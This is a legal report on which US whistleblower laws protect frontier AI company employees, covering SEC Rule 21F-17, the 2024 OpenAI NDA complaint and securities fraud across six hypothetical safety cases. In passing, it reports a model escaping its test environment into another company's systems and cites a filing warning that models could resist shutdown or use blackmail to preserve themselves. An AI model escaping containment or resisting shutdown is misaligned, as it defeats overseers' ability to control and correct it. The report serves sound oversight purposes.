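# Existing laws that employees of frontier AI companies can invoke when reporting risks

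## What whistleblower laws protect, and six safety concerns to test them on

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their own employer, to a person who can act on it. Whistleblower laws exist because the ordinary rules of American employment give such a person very little protection. In every state except Montana, the default is employment at will, which means that either the employer or the worker can end the job at any time, for any reason or none. If an employee writes to a government agency about a dangerous product and the company fires her the next morning, she has no claim unless an exception to the at-will rule covers her.

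Congress has never passed a general exception for private-sector workers and has instead legislated industry by industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* lists some of these laws. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad employees who report breaches of railroad safety law, the Food Safety Modernization Act similarly protects food company workers, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects workers in general who file complaints under that act. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers only federal government employees. Congress has passed no whistleblower law specifically for frontier AI companies, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

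State law fills part of the gap. California matters most because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there, and section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees who report a breach of any law. Under judge-made law, courts in many states also allow an employee to sue if her employer fired her for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Firing someone for reporting a threat to public safety often qualifies. But the doctrine varies by state and depends on how the court interprets the facts, so even with a lawyer's help an employee can seldom know beforehand whether it will cover her.

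### Four things a law can give

Whistleblower protection laws serve four different purposes, and few statutes serve all four.

The most common protection is anti-retaliation protection, which bans firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for making certain kinds of reports. The employee enforces it herself, by suing or filing a complaint with an agency, and can win money or her old job back. Each statute sets its own conditions on who may report, on what subject and to whom. A report that meets the conditions on content and recipient is a protected disclosure. Sending the same facts to a newspaper may not be protected.

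Even an employee who meets every condition must link the punishment to the report, and at-will employers can usually offer another explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes such a dispute at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissal may still discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

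Some whistleblower laws also pay people who report. An award programme gives the whistleblower a share of the penalties that the government collects because of her report. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012. The False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the government, instead allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of whatever the government recovers. These payments help with a problem that anti-retaliation law handles badly. In an industry with a handful of employers, a court order giving a whistleblower her old job back may be worth little.

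The law also protects some disclosures of trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At a frontier AI company, this can include test results, training methods and the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model). An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can be sued and even prosecuted. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity from both to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers only liability for the disclosure, so an employee who is fired may also need a claim for wrongful dismissal.

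Finally, whistleblower laws can stop companies from using contracts to silence employees. Technology companies routinely require employees to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to share the company's information, and some add non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2024 exit paperwork, which made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or give up equity they had already earned. American courts generally enforce the contracts adults sign. They sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower on public policy grounds, but an employee can't be sure of that in advance, and the prospect of defending a lawsuit can keep her quiet even if she would win it. Some statutes and regulations therefore make such terms unenforceable or prohibit companies from imposing them.

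Because different laws serve these purposes, an employee may have one form of help and lack another. She might have complete immunity for giving a secret test report to a federal agency, but no statute that stops the company from firing her for it.

### The need for a violation

Most of these laws protect a report only if it concerns a breach of law, called the reportable violation. For AI, this condition matters more than any detail of remedies. Some statutes cover only one kind of violation, such as securities fraud. California's section 1102.5 covers a breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation, but the report must still concern a breach of some law. The trade-secret immunity has the same limit.

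A whistleblower usually doesn't have to be right that the company broke the law. She needs a reasonable belief, which means that she sincerely thinks it did and that a reasonable person with her knowledge and training could think so too. Suppose a tester tells the SEC that her company lied to investors about a test, and it later emerges that the published sentence referred to an earlier version of the model. She keeps her protection if her mistake was reasonable.

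This standard can protect an employee who is reasonably mistaken about a violation, but she must believe there is one. Most statutes therefore would not protect a tester who reports a release she considers lawful, even if she thinks it is very dangerous.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that the usual whistleblower laws deal with lawbreaking, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Bullock and Arnold describe an invented company whose new model can, after a little manipulation by the user, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. They think a prosecutor willing to use broad criminal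 statutes might succeed after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The legal position of an employee who reports in confidence and loses her job is just as uncertain. They compare this to the case of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. The courts had hardly settled whether it was legal when successors appeared with slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005.

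There are still reasons for the restriction. A rule that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's weights or methods by hiring someone who had access to them. It could also protect the publication of details that help others reproduce a dangerous capability, meaning something a model can do that could cause severe harm. These are good arguments against protecting all disclosures to all recipients, but they are much weaker against protecting a confidential report of serious danger to a government office. Legislators have accepted such reports elsewhere. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety whether or not anyone has broken a law, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions. Among the states, Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the general requirement that a report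 concern a violation of law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Illinois statute also protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. Illinois is therefore a second exception, but most frontier AI employees work in California.

The signatories were right that a dangerous capability is often lawful in itself. But the company's conduct around the capability may be unlawful, including what it tells investors or government customers, what it exports, and whose computers its systems enter. How much this helps an employee depends on the particular law and facts.

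### Law written for AI

California has gone furthest with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes proposed federal legislation that would displace all three states' laws.

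At the federal level there is only a bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law in the development or use of AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law was broken in that last case. According to Whistleblower Network News, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights, and the bill offers whistleblowers no financial award.

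Its prospects are unclear. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still circulating language for the defence bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again under new Democratic majorities.

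For now, an employee whose concern or job falls outside SB 53 depends on laws written for other subjects: securities, government contracts, employment in California, consumer protection, exports, crime, privacy, copyright and trade secrets.

### Six cases

This report tests each of those laws on the same six hypothetical concerns, cases A to F. In each case, the employee has seen the evidence firsthand and sincerely believes the danger is serious.

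*Case A.* Safety tests show that a model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model without disclosing the result. The Institute for Law & AI uses almost the same example and concludes that California's general statute would not protect an employee who reported it, unless the company's actions broke a law. The company has not lied, so much depends on whether it had a duty to disclose the result.

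*Case B.* This is the same as case A, except that the company has told the public and its investors that the model passed its safety tests. The danger is the same, but the employee's legal position is much stronger because she can now report a false statement, and several bodies of law punish false statements to people who rely on them.

*Case C.* The company guards its model weights so poorly that a foreign state could steal them. The state would then have the model itself and could remove its safeguards. Because the company would be the victim of the theft, it is harder to say what law the company has broken. The federal bill would expressly cover this concern.

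*Case D.* An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, enters an outside organisation's computers without permission while the company is testing it. This happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told the government. The employee in case D reports after the intrusion, so she can point to an event that would plainly be a crime if a person had done it on purpose. It is less clear whether anyone at the company committed a crime, since the intrusion could have happened without anyone there intending it.

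*Case E.* The company skips a safety test that its published policy promises. No outsider has been harmed, and the model may well be safe. A company does not ordinarily break the law by departing from its own policy, but it may if customers or investors relied on the promise, or if a statute or contract binds the company to keep it.

*Case F.* An unreleased model shows signs that its developers may be unable to control it. The company has said nothing false about the model, has not sold it and has harmed no one. Of the six cases, this is the furthest from a reportable violation. The federal bill might not cover it either. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill's requirement of a substantial and specific danger to exclude fears of highly speculative future harm, so the employee's protection would depend on how strong the signs were.

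## The SEC rule against silencing employees and the 2024 OpenAI complaint

Federal securities law limits what companies, private or publicly traded, may write into their employees' contracts. Since 2011, an SEC rule has barred anyone from hindering reports to the agency about possible securities violations. In the summer of 2024, less than two months after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, whistleblowers from the company asked the SEC to enforce that rule against it.

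### What departing employees had to sign

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox on 17 May 2024, made the agreement public. It banned criticism of the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested (already earned) equity. For many employees, equity was the larger part of their expected pay and could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared human-level AI, refused to sign. He said publicly that he had to give up what would probably have become a huge sum.

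A few days later Vox published some of the underlying documents. A termination letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, but in two cases that Vox reviewed the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares, instead of cancelling his equity. Because OpenAI's shares had no public market, he would have kept equity that he could not sell.

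Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on papers from April 2023 that let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its own discretion, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked at its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. The dispute matters less under the SEC rule than it did to the staff, because the rule's text doesn't mention what a company's managers knew or intended.

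OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within a week. On 23 May it told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from theirs "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The memo, which CNBC also saw, waived clauses against recruiting former colleagues. Former employees released from the non-disparagement clause could now criticise OpenAI, but they still had the ordinary duty of confidentiality, so they could not publish confidential test results to support their criticism.

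Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, doubted that the release was worth much. OpenAI had received nothing in exchange for it, and contracts normally need an exchange to be binding. OpenAI had also made no promise about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Mowshowitz is a commentator, not a lawyer, and a court might well hold OpenAI to a written promise that a former employee had relied on. But she would have to go to court to find out, with her equity at stake in the meantime.

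### The wording of Rule 21F-17(a)

Withdrawing the terms did not settle whether they had been lawful. Congress created the SEC's award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, and the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 the following year to stop companies from using contracts to keep people from contacting it. The rule appears in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It prohibits "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the SEC's staff "about a possible securities law violation", including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality ...".

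Because the violation need only be "possible", the SEC can enforce the rule without finding any fraud at the company. On the SEC's reading, it also doesn't need to find an employee who was silenced. An employee whose contract requires her to ask permission before talking to a regulator may never call, and nobody will learn that she wanted to. If the SEC had to prove that a clause had silenced someone, the most effective clauses would be the hardest to punish.

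The rule makes an exception for certain information that lawyers hold because they represent a client, so it protects a company's in-house counsel less fully than its engineers. Under the rule's second paragraph, SEC staff don't need consent from the company's lawyers to talk to an employee who has contacted the SEC.

An employee cannot sue for damages under Rule 21F-17, and if the company fires her, she must rely on another provision for protection against retaliation. The SEC enforces the rule, almost always through a settlement in which the company pays a penalty and rewrites its contracts.

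### How the SEC has applied it

The first case, in April 2015, concerned KBR, an engineering and construction contractor. KBR made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC acknowledged that it knew of no employee whom KBR had stopped from coming forward. It still imposed a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that had represented the whistleblower. KBR also agreed to tell employees who had signed the statement since August 2011 that they did not need the company's permission to contact the government.

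J.P. Morgan Securities paid far more, $18 million, in January 2024 in a case involving clients rather than employees. When the firm paid a client more than $1,000 to settle a complaint, it often required the client to keep secret the settlement, the facts behind it and the existence of the agreement. The agreement let clients answer questions from the SEC but not contact the agency on their own initiative.

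For an employee of a frontier AI company, the most useful order is the September 2023 one against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company. Its separation agreements let departing employees complain to government agencies but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC decided that taking away the award was itself an impediment to reporting, and Monolith paid $225,000.

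The SEC could enforce Rule 21F-17 against Monolith because the rule applies to any "person". Private companies also sell shares to investors, and lying to make such a sale can be securities fraud even if the shares never trade publicly. In 2024 OpenAI, like Monolith, was private and had sold stakes to outside investors. Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, wrote that the SEC's rules extend to privately held companies, and the Monolith case shows that this is true of Rule 21F-17. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* (2024) warned that employees of private AI companies could not use the protections in Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an earlier law against corporate fraud. That warning was about laws against retaliation, which have their own definitions of which companies and people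 they cover.

These orders are weak precedents because the companies settled. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) points out that, as a result, no court has decided whether contract language of this kind impedes whistleblowers. A settlement also does not bind anyone else. A footnote in the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026), the most recent of the orders, limits its findings to that company and that proceeding.

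A company that chose to fight could also argue that the rule exceeds the SEC's authority, a question Bishop raises in the title of *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* The argument is that the rule covers every person, while the part of the statute behind it is narrower. The National Law Review reports one decision, by a federal trial court in New York, that rejected this argument. That decision does not bind other courts, and since 2024 federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. So far it has been cheaper for companies to pay and change their forms than to litigate these questions.

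### The letter of 1 July 2024

OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, then sent a seven-page letter to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. Their lawyer wrote it on behalf of "one or more" clients, whose names and number remain secret. The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Congress, and The Washington Post got it from a source there and published its contents on 13 July. The contracts attached to the complaint stayed confidential, so outsiders know them mainly through the lawyers' description and the exit documents that Vox had published.

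Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged defects in OpenAI's agreements. The complaint letter cited earlier SEC orders for each one.

The complaint's first objection was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The lawyers relied on a 2022 order against Brink's, the security company, whose confidentiality agreements also lacked an exception for whistleblowers. Applying that order to OpenAI takes a small extra step, because the SEC would have to accept that an employee might read a promise not to criticise the company as covering a confidential report to a regulator. With millions of dollars at risk, a cautious employee could easily read it that way.

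According to the letter, employees also needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This charge had more support in past SEC orders. The lawyers cited four, starting with KBR and including one from 2016 against BlueLinx, a distributor of building products. If the letter described OpenAI's contracts accurately, the clause closely resembled terms that the SEC had been punishing for nine years.

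The third complaint was that OpenAI required employees to keep confidential the agreements that contained the unlawful terms. The precedent was the J.P. Morgan case, in which clients had not been free to reveal that their settlements existed. Such secrecy makes it harder for employees to find out that parts of their contract are unenforceable, because they may not show it to anyone. It may also explain why OpenAI's exit terms stayed out of the press for so long. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019.

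Finally, the lawyers alleged that OpenAI made employees waive the awards Congress created for whistleblowers. They cited five orders from 2016 to 2023, against BlueLinx, a health insurer, an asset manager, a bank and a video-streaming company. They did not cite the order against Monolith, a private company that had used the same kind of waiver, though it would have answered the most obvious objection to the complaint, that OpenAI was also private.

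The lawyers asked the SEC for four things:

- an order that OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA for inspection;
- notice to all past and current employees of the company's violations and of their right to report;
- a fine for every improper agreement;
- an order that the company correct the "culture of secrecy" its past actions had created.

KBR's settlement was a direct precedent for notifying people who had already signed, and the SEC routinely imposed fines. It had less precedent for the fourth request, because its orders under the rule deal with contracts and policies, and a culture is much harder to define in a settlement. The lawyers also argued that OpenAI should be penalized even though it had already changed its paperwork in May, noting that KBR had paid a fine despite agreeing to fix its language.

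According to the separate *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), the whistleblowers' complaint sought an SEC investigation of both the NDAs and any misconduct they might have kept employees from disclosing. Kohn added that the agreements might violate federal obstruction law, referring to the crime of retaliating against people who inform law enforcement.

The letter cited Executive Order 14110 as a reason for the SEC to act quickly. President Biden's 2023 order told federal agencies to use their existing powers to address the risks of AI, and the lawyers wrote that it required enforcing the rule at AI companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The whistleblowers can no longer cite it to argue that enforcement should be a priority, but their legal claim is unaffected because Rule 21F-17 is based on Dodd-Frank.

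### What came of the complaint

The Decoder reported that July that OpenAI had responded by saying its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its departure process. Such a policy would not necessarily have kept a restrictive contract from violating the rule. The SEC found that Monolith's agreements broke the rule even though they expressly allowed reports to the government, because they made employees give up whistleblower awards.

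On 1 August Senator Grassley, who later introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill, wrote to Altman about the matter. His staff had already spoken with OpenAI's staff twice in July and requested records (Grassley, 2024). He asked for answers to three questions by 15 August. The first was whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and would supply the new versions. The second was how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities since the start of 2023, and whether the company had allowed it. The third was how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that time and how they had ended. The second question was the most telling, because the answer could provide evidence that the consent clause had worked as the whistleblowers feared. But a low number of requests could mean either that the clause had frightened employees into silence or that it was harmless.

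The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over its contracts. In September 2024, two months after the letter leaked, the agency settled seven more cases under the rule, none of them against OpenAI. Gensler left office in January 2025. Regulatory Oversight describes the Foot Locker case of May 2026 as the first under the rule since Paul Atkins succeeded him, so there was no order against OpenAI in Atkins's first year either. The lack of action doesn't mean the SEC found the contracts lawful. Its investigations are confidential, and it can close one without explaining why or disclosing that it was ever open.

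The Foot Locker case is the best guide to how the SEC now enforces the rule. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing executives and other employees signed separation agreements to receive severance pay. As at Monolith, the agreements let them file charges and help with government investigations but made them give up any money that might result. The SEC did not need to show that Foot Locker had ever enforced the waiver or that the waiver had discouraged anyone. Foot Locker paid $148,000 even though it had removed the language on its own before SEC staff contacted it and, by the time of the order, had been acquired and was no longer public. The law firm Pillsbury found the case notable because the SEC brought it without any apparent fraud or harm to investors.

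That reading of the rule is generous to employees, and OpenAI's whistleblowers could cite almost every part of it, but the penalties are usually small. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates that Foot Locker's penalty came to $1,000 for each agreement. At that rate, a company with 2,000 unlawful contracts would owe $2 million, which is less than the equity that a single departing OpenAI employee might have had at stake. The SEC can ask for much more, as it did with J.P. Morgan, but that case is the exception. Most of these fines would hardly matter to a frontier AI company that wanted to keep its staff quiet. It would probably care more about the publicity and about having to write to everyone who had signed.

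Regulatory Oversight concludes from Foot Locker that the SEC under Atkins will keep protecting whistleblowers. One case in more than a year is weak evidence for that, especially since the agency settled seven in a single month under Gensler. The SEC also has fewer people to bring such cases. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 provided for 1,178 full-time positions in the Enforcement Division, down from 1,424 in fiscal 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*. The rule is still in force, and a company that ignores it runs some risk, but an employee can't count on the SEC to find an unlawful clause unless someone reports it.

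OpenAI may soon be dealing with the SEC for reasons unrelated to its treatment of employees. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general asked the agency to examine the company's planned share offering carefully, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). Their letter was about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

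### What the rule does in the six cases

Rule 21F-17 is most useful in case B, where the company has misled investors about its safety tests. An employee who takes the real results to the SEC is reporting a possible securities violation. Her NDA may well cover the results, but the rule bars the company from enforcing it, or threatening to enforce it, over her report. If her contract requires her to ask permission first or give up a whistleblower award, the company has broken the rule even if she ignores the clause and reports anyway.

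The rule covers only what she tells the SEC. It does not cover sending the same results to a newspaper, posting them online, or reporting them to another agency, even though a biosecurity office would understand the danger much better than a securities regulator.

In cases C, D and E, the rule helps the employee only if the company misled investors about its security, the intrusion or the skipped test. In case A, it helps only if the company's silence misled investors. In case F, she has nothing to bring to the SEC. The Center for AI Policy pointed out in 2024 that even at a public company, employees have to tie their worries about AI safety to a breach of securities law.

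The rule may still help an employee in case A or F indirectly. Lawyers who rewrite an NDA to satisfy the SEC often permit reports to any government body, because one broad exception is simpler than a list. KBR's corrected statement mentioned the SEC, the Justice Department, Congress and the inspectors general of federal agencies. A clause like that would let an AI company's employee talk to officials who know about weapons or cybersecurity. But KBR's wording covered reports of "possible violations of federal law or regulation", so a tester who thought the release was dangerous but legal would still be bound by her NDA.

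## When a safety concern amounts to securities fraud

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, is the main federal ban on securities fraud. It applies to lies about any subject, so a company can break it with a false statement about a model's test results as easily as with one about its profits. To prove a violation, the SEC must show four things:

- The company made a false statement of fact, or left out a fact that its other statements needed in order not to mislead.
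- The statement or omission met the requirement of materiality. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable investor would probably think that the missing fact significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.
- The speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless about the truth.
- The deception had a connection with someone's purchase or sale of a security.

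An investor who sues for damages must also prove that she relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to prove either, so a tester can report a false safety claim before anything has gone wrong. If the company made the claim while selling shares, the SEC can also use section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which cover careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

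Like Rule 21F-17, Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million from investors by exaggerating what its technology could do. In August 2026 the SEC settled a much smaller case against GenesisAI, a startup that had made up a customer waiting list for its marketplace of AI models, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026).

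A public company must report to investors regularly, which gives its employees more statements to check. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have done this for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November with a record offering of $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

### Silence and reassurance

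Rule 10b-5 does not require a company to tell investors everything they would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the company's subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that an international regulation was about to restrict in shipping. Macquarie did not discuss the regulation in its reports. Its share price fell by about 41% when it later announced a drop in the storage business, and an investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the problem earlier.

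The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a pure omission, meaning complete silence on a subject, cannot support a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. A half-truth can still support such a suit. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

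The SEC can act in more cases than private investors can, because it can enforce its disclosure requirements directly. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) describes the two most relevant ones. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to disclose the material factors that make an investment risky. Item 303 requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. When a company first sells shares to the public, investors can also sue under section 11 of the Securities Act if the registration statement, the document that describes the offering, left out a material fact that it had to contain. They don't have to prove intent to deceive.

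Companies also escape liability for statements that are too vague for an investor to rely on, which courts call puffery. "Safety is our highest priority" is a typical example, since nobody can prove it false. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed as puffery the SEC's claims about press releases and blog posts from SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. He let the SEC proceed with its claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described specific password and access controls that the SEC said did not exist. SolarWinds wrote the page for customers, but investors could read it too. By the same reasoning, an employee in case C would have something to report if her company had published detailed, false claims about how it protects its model weights.

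Opinions fall between fact and puffery. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker omits facts that undercut its basis. The statement "We believe this model is safe to release" might therefore be a half-truth if the company's own testers had concluded the opposite and investors would have assumed the testers agreed.

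A promise is harder still to classify. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is more definite than a slogan, but the company decides how long is necessary. A delay that outsiders thought too short would not make the promise fraudulent. An employee would need evidence that Amodei didn't intend to keep the promise when he made it, such as evidence that the company had already decided to meet a release date whatever its tests showed.

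### Four of the cases under Rule 10b-5

Case B comes closest to an ordinary fraud, because the claim that the model passed its safety tests is specific and can be checked against a document. The employee should first find out what the company meant by "passed", because it may have set the threshold for failure so high that the model technically passed. Even then, the claim could be a half-truth if investors would have understood it to mean that the model gave no substantial help toward a biological weapon.

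Materiality would be the main dispute. The company would argue that investors care about revenue and that the test result had no effect on it. The employee could reply that a model that can help make weapons exposes the company to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. Drug companies offer the nearest comparison. In fiscal 2026 the SEC settled with the former chief executive and former finance chief of a biopharmaceutical company over misleading statements about what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said about the company's main drug (Legal 500, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). The comparison only partly helps the employee, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market and no American agency has the same general power over AI models. A bad test result therefore threatens an AI company's sales less directly.

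She would also have to connect the result to the person who made the statement. An executive who repeated what his staff had told him may have been honestly mistaken. Evidence that he received the result before he spoke would help the SEC more than further detail about the test. In May 2026 the agency's new enforcement director, David Woodcock, stressed that the SEC "recognizes the difference between error and fraud", according to Davis Polk's *New SEC enforcement director highlights division priorities*.

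In case A the company has published nothing about the dangerous result, and under *Macquarie* silence is a weak basis for a fraud claim. The employee should look for related statements the company did make. If it released a safety report that listed the reassuring tests but left out the biological one, the report may be a half-truth. If the company is public or about to be, she can also argue that Item 105 required it to disclose the risk. Without such a statement or duty, she is reporting a danger but not a securities violation.

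The result in case E, where the company skips a test that its policy promises, depends heavily on how the policy is worded. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled on a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code that the company publicly advertised. The court held that the code described what the company hoped for and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. A safety policy that begins "we aim to" or "we are committed to" would probably get the same treatment. But "We test every model for biological risk before release" describes a present practice, and it becomes false if the company skips the test and then repeats the sentence to investors. The employee's case is stronger still if the company says that it tested the particular model in question.

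Case F gives her the weakest basis for reporting securities fraud, because the company has said nothing false about the unreleased model that it may be unable to control. That could change when the company sells shares. If it told buyers that its models might one day resist control while its researchers were already seeing signs of resistance, it would be describing something it already knew about as only a possibility.

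### Risk factors that have already happened

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 is the most extensive example of this kind of disclosure. Risk factors, which describe what could go wrong for shareholders, fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's took up 38 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to preserve themselves, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would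 be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Such warnings make some fraud claims harder to prove. An investor who has read them can't easily say that she thought the models were safe, and an employee who reports that a model is dangerous may only be telling the SEC what the company has already disclosed. In the SolarWinds case, the judge dismissed the SEC's claim about the company's risk factors because they had described the danger of a cyberattack plainly enough. A company can also defend its predictions by pointing to the warnings that came with them. A 1995 statute includes a version of this defence, but it applies only to private suits, not SEC actions, and excludes initial public offerings.

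Warning investors that something may happen does not excuse a company for hiding that it already has. Facebook learned in 2015 that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. For more than two years afterward, it told investors only that someone "may" misuse users' data. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the resulting charges, without admitting them. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California allowed investors to sue over the same wording. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Other appeals courts have been less willing to treat a risk warning as a statement about the past, so the rule is firmest in California, where most frontier AI companies are.

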